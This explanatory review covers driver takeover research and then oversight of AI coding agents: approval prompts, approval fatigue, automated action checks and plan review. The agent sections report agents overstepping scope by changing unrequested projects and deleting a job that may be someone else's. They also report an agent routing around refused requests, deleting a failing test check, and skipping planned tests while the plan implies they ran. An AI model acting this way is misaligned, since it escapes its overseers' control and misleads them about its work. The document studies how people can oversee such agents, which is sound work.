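If drivers need more time to become aware of the situation than the time budget allows, the car could alert them earlier. Lu tested a monitoring request, an alert to watch the road because a takeover may soon be necessary. The automation keeps driving, and the driver can go back to the other activity if no takeover is needed.

In a simulator, 41 drivers played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove itself. The analysis included 38 of them. On each drive, the car passed five zebra crossings in town at 50 km/h, and pedestrians stepped out at two of them. In one condition, a voice said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before every crossing. If pedestrians appeared, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, which left drivers five seconds to avoid them. In the other condition, drivers got only the takeover request.

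| Measure | Takeover request only | Monitoring request first |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes already on the road at the takeover request | 15 of 67 cases | 61 of 68 cases |
| Hands on the wheel, relative to the takeover request | 2.6 s after | 0.4 s before |
| Start of braking after the takeover request | 2.3 s | 1.9 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 26.5 | 20.6 |

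Drivers braked 0.44 seconds earlier with monitoring requests, a gain of about six metres at that speed. This is much less than the seven seconds of extra warning, probably because the pedestrians were hidden until the takeover request, so drivers could get ready but couldn't yet see the hazard. They seldom overreacted, braking at only one of 114 crossings without pedestrians. Of the 38 drivers, 31 preferred the system with monitoring requests.

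In a final drive, the car gave the monitoring request but no takeover request when pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, even though all three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said they had been relying on the takeover request. In the earlier drives, a takeover request had come every time pedestrians appeared, so drivers had learned to wait for one. Drivers could learn the same habit over months of using a real car.

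The car can give a monitoring request only where it can predict trouble, for example from a map of crossings and roadworks. Drivers may also start to ignore frequent requests that turn out to be unnecessary. The drives lasted about 14 minutes, too short to show whether people would still look up after many requests at empty crossings.

### How far apart should two warnings be?

With a two-stage warning, the driver always has to take over after the first message, but not immediately. Zhang and colleagues tested how long the gap between the two messages should be. Thirty-two drivers played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h. They heard "attention please", then "take over please" three, five, seven or nine seconds later. The second message came seven seconds before an obstacle.

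Drivers prepared best with a five-second gap, judging by how soon they put their hands on the wheel and how they rated their awareness. They took over faster after gaps of five or seven seconds than after three or nine. Three seconds may be too short for drivers to get ready, and after nine their attention may have returned to the game.

This result comes from easy takeovers, with no other traffic and one lane always free. Five seconds can't be best in every situation, because a driver in heavy traffic has more to take in. The awareness scores were also only self-ratings, from the SART questionnaire.

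A driver may also get distracted after the request to take over, for example by a ringing phone. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested whether telling people in advance what they will have to do still helps in this case. Forty-five people watched driving videos and got a cue that either named the coming task (changing lane or changing speed) or could mean either one. After the cue, they sometimes had to decide whether a string of letters was a word before they could do the driving task.

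People responded 50 milliseconds faster with the specific cue when nothing interrupted them, and still responded 37 milliseconds faster after an interruption. Both effects are tiny compared with the seconds that a takeover requires. However, people responded by pressing buttons, and practised the same two tasks many times. In a real takeover, the driver has to find the hazard first, so naming it might save much more time.

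### Does it matter what the driver was doing?

*Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving* (Miller, Sun and colleagues, 2015) compared supervising a car with reading and with watching a film. Forty-eight students in a simulator did each activity for 8.5 minutes, in different orders. After each period, they had five seconds to take control, and soon afterwards a car cut in front of them or a pedestrian stepped into the road.

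Supervising made people drowsy. In the third period, 13 of the 16 students who were supervising showed signs of drowsiness, meaning they yawned at least twice or closed their eyes for more than five seconds. Three of the 32 who were reading or watching the film did. The paper gives rates of 27% for supervising and 6% for the other activities, which seem to understate the problem because they match these counts divided by all 48 students.

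The more alert students did not take over better. In the third period, supervisors pressed the button to take control after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 for readers and 4.8 for film watchers. The first two periods showed no such difference. Students began to avoid the hazard equally quickly whatever they had been doing, and kept a similar distance from it. Almost everyone avoided a collision, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The handover was also complete before the hazard appeared, which gave readers time to put the tablet down.

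Reading and films may be useful for keeping a Level 3 driver awake if the car can give enough warning, but they don't keep the driver informed about the road. The trivia game in Neubauer and colleagues' experiment had a similar limitation.

Some activities are also harder to put down than others. The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports an experiment in which 97 people tried several activities in two driving simulators. They watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris, read a magazine, solved puzzles, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn. After two to four minutes, the car prompted them to take over because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared.

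When asked to take over driving, people put down a magazine quickly and consistently. Those using a phone often kept watching or playing after they had started to drive, and their takeover times were short only because they hadn't stopped doing so first. Even putting the lid back on a pen could delay a takeover. After the request, people looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors.

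Most experiments give people one activity, but drivers who are free to choose may switch between a message, a video and a game. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) let 32 people switch freely in a simulator and compared this with assigning them one activity. Eye tracking recorded what they looked at during the 20 seconds before each takeover request.

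| Median | One set activity | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of activity in the last 20 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| Looks at the traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Trust in the car, out of 100 | 71 | 78 |
| Self-rated readiness to take over, out of 100 | 62 | 52 |

When people could freely choose their activity, they looked at the road less, trusted the car more and felt less ready to take over. The link between being absorbed in an activity and having a collision also depended on whether people had this choice, but the link between absorption and reaction time did not. In statistical models, the number of activities, the number of switches and the time since the last switch helped predict how a takeover would go.

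The ranking of predictors doesn't show that switching makes takeovers worse. A variable can predict an outcome without causing it, and the ranking doesn't show whether more switching went with better or worse takeovers. The comparisons also treat repeated takeovers by the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment does suggest that studies that assign a single activity overestimate how often real drivers will look up.

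### Can a driver watch the road and still crash?

Manufacturers of Level 2 cars often try to keep drivers ready by checking whether their eyes are on the road or their hands on the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested both kinds of check with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each person supervised a car that followed another vehicle almost perfectly for 30 minutes, at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle ahead then swerved and revealed a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car in the lane, about three seconds away.

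In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

The other 76 people had to avoid the obstacle themselves. All of them received reminders when they looked away for too long, and 30 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixty had attended training that used videos to explain that the car would not detect some obstacles.

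The reminders changed where people looked and what they did with their hands. Shortly before the obstacle, people with reminders spent 93% of the time looking at the road, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 participants (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many said they had trusted the car to deal with it, or had realised too late that it would not.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't noticeably help. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed the same 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021) and found that the requirement did not lead them to respond earlier. With so few people, though, a moderate benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

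The drivers who crashed differed from the others much more clearly in how much they trusted the car. All of them reported high trust in its ability to handle the obstacle, while drivers with low trust responded earlier and avoided it. But all the drivers rated their trust after the event, so what they had just done may have affected their ratings.

The experiment can't show whether attention reminders prevent crashes, because everyone who had to avoid the obstacle received them. The reminders may well have prevented some crashes, since drivers who crashed in the last experiment had looked away more often just beforehand than drivers who didn't crash. The test track probably made crashes more likely, because a test leader and a safety driver were in the car and some drivers thought hitting the obstacle wouldn't be dangerous.

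Checking that drivers have their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel can't detect a driver who is watching an obstacle and waiting for the car to brake. The three drivers in Lu's study who hit pedestrians made the same mistake. They perceived the situation well, but their mental model of the car was wrong, so they projected the wrong outcome. Telling people about the car's limits didn't reliably correct this after the car had driven almost perfectly for half an hour. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either stop relying on the driver to step in or keep the driver actively sharing control.

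A practice failure might correct drivers' mental model better than a warning, but one failure wasn't enough in the second experiment. The car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did not correct the drift, and five later hit the bag.

Brief questions during the drive, discussed earlier, have a similar limitation. A driver who has just answered one may notice an obstacle sooner but still expect the car to avoid it.

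### What do the rules require?

UN Regulation 171 has covered Level 2 systems since September 2024. The driver remains responsible for the driving, and the car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and give increasingly urgent warnings if not. Earlier European rules focused on the driver's hands. Pipkorn and colleagues write that the car had to show a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and add a sound after 30. Checking the driver's eyes is an improvement, because someone can hold the wheel while reading a phone, but it wouldn't have identified the drivers who stared at the rubbish bag.

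UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but an amendment has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. The car must check that the driver is available to respond. After a takeover request, the driver has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop, except in a severe failure.

These ten seconds give a driver more leeway than a ten-second time budget in a simulator. In Lu's crossing experiment, the automation switched off at the moment of the request, and the car would hit the pedestrians if nobody acted. Under Regulation 157, the car keeps driving itself during the ten seconds. A driver who looks up after two seconds still has eight to study the road, which is enough to learn roughly where the other cars are but perhaps not how fast they are going.

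British law gives the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car a separate role, the user-in-charge. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed it in 2022, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted it. In June 2025 the government said it planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

While the self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge doesn't have to watch the road and isn't responsible for how the car drives. They have to stay fit to drive and respond to a takeover request. When the time allowed for the takeover runs out, they are responsible for the driving again, whether or not they understand the traffic. Participants in the Department for Transport experiment weren't told about a ten-second limit, and some took longer than that to take over.

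## Do approval prompts keep people aware of what an AI agent does?

A coding agent can stop and wait for its overseer, unlike a car on a motorway. Each approval prompt pauses the work until the developer answers, and a long job may include dozens of these pauses. If developers used them to catch up on what the agent had done, prompts would be an easy way to keep them informed.

Most of the public data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its manual page *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which the agent can read files freely but needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Developers can also write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt.

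### What does a good answer require?

Suppose the agent moving the shop's order records is about to run a script called "migrate". To answer the prompt well, the developer needs to know what the script will change, whether that is part of the job, and whether they could undo it. They can't learn any of this from the script's name.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. In 80 reports, users had let the agent take every action without a prompt because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

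Even a full description of a command may not reveal a problem to the person approving it. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. Cancelling a job is ordinary, so only someone who knew whose job it was could see the problem.

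Developers seem to judge requests by their context. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 64% said they looked harder at unexpected requests, and 67% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. But developers can recognize a request as unexpected only if they already know roughly what the agent should be doing. Answering a prompt well therefore depends on awareness they have to get from somewhere else.

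### One step or the whole task?

Each approval prompt covers one action, but a series of acceptable actions can add up to a bad result. The developer might approve a test run, an edit to a test file and a second test run. Each request looks reasonable, but together they let the agent delete the check that was failing.

One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It also changed others, without exceeding its permissions. After another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

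Developers also step in more often to correct the agent's direction than to stop it from doing something dangerous. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they intervened when the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 51% when it changed more than they had requested, and 34% over risky or destructive commands.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move from approving steps to following the task. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its agents and published the results in February 2026. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, new users let everything run without approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often.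 They may be paying closer attention to the task, or they may interrupt more because, without prompts to reject, they have no other way to stop an action.

### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic reported in its engineering post that users approved 93% of prompts. It attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, put the figure at 97%.

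Most requests are probably safe, as Anthropic concedes. If five of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions, a careful developer might reject all five, along with 25 harmless actions that they would rather the agent did differently. A careless developer might reject one dangerous action and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts, so the approval rate alone doesn't show which kind of developer is more common.

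The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret too. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Such rules mostly remove routine requests, so one would expect people to reject a larger share of the rest. They rejected a smaller share, which could be because they were more fatigued or because the agents behaved better.

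Anthropic contrasts single actions with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they clearly don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a command does. The option for rejecting a plan is also labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so many of these rejections are probably ordinary revisions.

Quick approval can even be sensible. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to check properly, a developer would spend nearly three hours checking prompts to catch one dangerous command. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the command would do.

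### Would people notice a dangerous command?

Testing whether people check approval prompts requires planting a request they should reject. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

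Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that reviews actions in place of the user. The announcement gives the totals and the cases in which only one of them caught the command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
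| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The reply about safe requests doesn't apply here, because this request wasn't safe and most testers approved it anyway. They also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline could be a vigilance decrement, or the testers may have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing 50 of them. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands. That rate would help to show whether they got worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones (a loss of sensitivity) or became less willing to reject commands (a change in criterion). If they rejected 3% of harmless commands early on and 0.5% later, their sensitivity would have stayed the same, at a d′ of about 0.93. Testers who had reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start.

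The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of what developers would do with their own systems. The testers had little to lose if a command destroyed something, and may not have known what was worth protecting in the test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual.

The comparison also favoured the automated check because the commands' danger was clear from their text. The engineering post describes a harder test, with 52 real agent actions that went beyond what an employee wanted. The version of the check in use at the time missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user can add the most in these cases, because users know what they have agreed to.

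A smaller experiment by other researchers had results consistent with the test with paid testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

People's own accounts are more flattering. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to go faster. The researchers warn designers not to treat a long record of approvals as evidence of what the user wants, because it may reflect fatigue or deadlines.

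### What happens to awareness when the prompts go?

Anthropic used its results to justify replacing most prompts with the automated check, which it calls auto mode. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its other apps.

It also cited evidence from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, auto mode's advantage would disappear.

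Anthropic measured whether somebody or something stopped the dangerous action. It didn't ask the testers what the agent was working on or what it would do next, so the results can't show whether prompts kept the testers aware of the task. The automated check could make the work safer while leaving the developer less aware of it.

In auto mode, users get a notification when the check blocks an action, and they can look through a list of recent blocks. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, so users would have seen no such notification in the rest. Edits to project files mostly go ahead without a prompt, since developers can review them later. The software also nudges the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, but in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

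How much this reduces awareness depends on how people used the prompts. People who used them to follow the work lose a regular reminder of where the agent had got to, while those who approved them unread lose very little. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found individual permission messages easy to understand, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after switching permissions off. That setting has no automated check, but the user sees just as little as with one. Fewer interruptions could also leave people more attention for the direction of the task, which is what they mostly correct.

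Prompts return after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. These prompts are rare and follow a real suspicion, so research on the prevalence effect suggests that people should be more willing to reject them. But they may also reach a developer who hasn't looked at the agent for an hour, much as a takeover request reaches a driver who has been reading, although the agent will wait for an answer. Nobody seems to have tested how well people answer these prompts.

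Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who rarely reviews individual actions will have had little practice when such a change comes up.

### What do developers check instead?

With fewer prompts, people do more of their oversight by reviewing the finished work, which many developers already focused on. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, because they had usually split the job into small tasks that it finished quickly.

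They also described shortcuts for the review:

- They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had actually done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Each works as long as what developers can easily check reflects what matters. The last is the riskiest, because developers check least where they are least able to spot an error in other ways. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer jobs, so a quick look at the end covers less of the work.

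Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to review its actions more closely than other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers about both. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not significant.

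That measure covered seven types of action, so it included even a developer who let the agent use the internet freely but checked everything else. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly may also be reasonable. But 21% often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it may not be only because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

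The two jobs are different enough to explain the gap. A code reviewer has the finished text, can compare it with the old version, and can come back to it later. Someone who approves an action has to predict its effect in the middle of other work. That effect may never show up in the code. If the agent copies a password to another computer, the shop's code can still look correct. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have had no record to go back to.

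Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were also more careful with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. They may be more careful in general, or the habit of looking at concrete changes may help with both.

### When the code looks fine

Finished code gives a reviewer more information than a one-line prompt, but people still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The code for each task had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

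The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the fault. The tasks came in two rounds of three, and participants saw their results from the first round before starting the second. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, and software logged their typing, their tests and their messages to the agent.

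One task was to add up each gym member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal the error. A participant had to spot it by reading the code, or test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Success varied a great deal between tasks, from one person in 12 to nine in 12. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

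| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways. Almost everyone did some checking, but in 23 attempts the checking was generic, with participants rerunning an example that already worked or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five attempts, the evidence of the defect was on the screen but the participant didn't see what it meant. In situation awareness terms, they perceived the evidence but didn't comprehend it.

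People who missed a defect were usually still confident, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect probably makes people feel more thorough.

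The sensors didn't help much. Across the whole group, people who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often, but the difference in how often their eyes came to rest reversed when the researchers compared each person's successful and unsuccessful attempts. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish success from failure. Successful attempts took longer (10.8 minutes versus 5.8) and included a larger share of time without typing, which people may have spent reading and thinking. But some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so a long session is partly a result of having found one.

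Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Does a visible failure renew scrutiny?

Participants got better over the six tasks, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. More of their checks addressed a specific risk, and they recognised the defect more often when the evidence was present, but they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of this, and the results they saw between rounds probably mattered too. One participant, who had failed a task they thought they had passed, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Every participant saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

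Dissanayake and colleagues had expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly restores scrutiny and that a single success is enough to weaken it again.

The evidence for this is thin. Only six people had the correct task in between, and one more success in that group would double its rate. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.046). The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the paper's overall figures imply 14 fixed defects after a visible failure and these two groups account for 13.

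Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after the visible failure in a round (40%) than on those that came before it (39%). This comparison is also weak, because half of the tasks in the "before" group were in the second round, and everyone had already encountered a visible failure in the first.

The suggestion still deserves a larger test, because it matters more as agents improve. Real agents produce long runs of successful work between visible failures. If one success is enough to undo the effect, the overseer of an agent that visibly fails once a week may review only one piece of work carefully that week and approve the rest without careful review.

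## What else keeps people engaged with an AI agent's work?

If overseers look closely only after a visible failure, those with reliable agents need another reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed planting errors in agents' work, have collected many other ways to keep overseers engaged. They consider this urgent because they believe overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

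### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Overseers have to pay attention, judge critically and know the underlying work well enough to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people keep these abilities by using them, and that agents give them fewer chances to do so. For example, a developer who stops writing database code gradually gets worse at judging the agent's database code. Bainbridge described much the same problem in industrial plants.

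The paper also describes a feedback loop. Companies may treat users' approval as a sign that an agent has done well and train later versions to get more of it. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, later agents will produce more work like that, which makes careful review even harder.

Nobody has shown that this loop occurs. The evidence that people lose ability is indirect, since much of it comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and from developers' own accounts. It doesn't show how quickly people who oversee agents get worse at overseeing them.

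Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. However, in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed.

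Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly accepts this, but notes that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that no display can make up for a shift that is too long.

The last objection is that progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training AI systems on people's ratings would pass on the mistakes of tired raters. This doesn't answer the more modest objection that agents may become good enough that close oversight isn't worth the effort.

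### Six kinds of remedy

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six categories but test none of them. Researchers have studied approval prompts, automated checks and shared planning with people using real coding agents. They have studied milestone check-ins with people supervising a simulated agent that did other work, such as online shopping. Support for most of the other remedies comes from different settings.

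| Category | Examples | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own view first; answer a question before approving | People using AI advice about meals or reviewing AI writing plans |
| Decision design | Ask for approval only where it matters; review work in batches; let software check first | People using coding agents |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant errors; watch for reviews that get shorter | Mostly airport screening |
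| Training and exercises | Work without AI; practise evaluating its output | Aviation and simulated process control |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Other monitoring jobs |
| Role design | Choose qualified overseers; stop rewarding speed | Mostly theory about what effective oversight requires |

Role design would be the hardest to apply to coding agents. It includes separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the work is approved, and a developer who oversees their own agent nearly always benefits.

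### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

An overseer can write down their own judgement before looking at the agent's. In the database job, the developer would note how they would protect the old orders and what could go wrong, then open the agent's plan and investigate any differences. Writing first should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are features that make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait 30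 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped them resist wrong advice, although they still did worse on those questions than people with no AI. It didn't improve their results overall. Judging from the averages, they chose the right ingredient slightly less often when the AI was right, about 67% of the time compared with 72%. Cognitive forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

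The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than waiting. When people liked and trusted the system more, they also tended to do worse in cases where the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. They improved more on the complete decision, but about as much as other people at finding the right ingredient.

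Judging a picture of a meal takes seconds, but planning an hour-long database move without help could take much of the time the agent saves. A developer might instead write down their view on only one or two points, such as how to restore the orders if the move fails.

### Answering a question before a consequential step

A question can direct the overseer's thinking without requiring them to work out a complete answer. For instance, before an agent deletes an old database, it could ask the developer what they are assuming by approving the deletion. The developer might answer that a backup exists, and then realise that nobody has tried restoring it.

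*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ahana Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions on AI plans for writing tasks. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed a plan and the resulting draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

After a first look, one group chose a step and said what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another identified the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

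People accepted faulty work least often after the assumptions question and most often after the what-if question. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no question. The researchers conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but their main comparison doesn't show that it reduced overreliance at all.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the unadjusted results in two ways. The assumptions group ranked highest for accurate feedback in the unadjusted results, but after adjustment it had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without a question (an odds ratio of 0.45). People also did worse on tasks with errors in the unadjusted results, but better after adjustment. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had accidentally been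 set up to predict inaccurate feedback, in which case the assumptions question did help.

The questions didn't measurably raise workload. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, but those who answered it accepted the most faulty work, so popularity is a poor way to choose between questions.

### Agreeing on a plan

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. The developer can ask for revisions, and the agent starts work once the developer accepts the plan.

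Reviews of plans can be superficial too. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the code line by line. Another barely reviewed the code after seeing it described in the plan. If a developer skims the plan because they expect to check the code, then skims the code because they have seen the plan, they examine neither closely.

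Waypoint is a tool that makes plans easier to question. The agent has to list its assumptions and the evidence for them, the options it rejected, and the tests that will show whether each part works. The developer can comment on a line, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a test. The agent then revises the plan, and they repeat this until the developer accepts it.

Sixteen developers and students who regularly used coding agents each planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager. They planned one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex).

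| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |

People asked for more changes that mattered when they used Waypoint, but their scores on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan, answered from memory, weren't significantly different. Fifteen of the 16 participants still said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. With so few questions and participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain. People also became more willing to let the agent work alone, though there was no clear evidence that they understood its work better.

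Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans without supervision. Every result passed the researchers' tests of the required features, and so did 16 versions built without a plan. The tests were not thorough, since one version passed despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes.

The clearest benefit was that agents carried out more of the developers' own additions, such as showing how many days remained before a deleted bookmark disappeared for good. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 additions that the researchers could trace in the Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. Most of the failures in the ordinary plans were tests or other checks that the agents never ran. A developer who treats the plan as a record of the work would therefore sometimes believe that the agent had run them.

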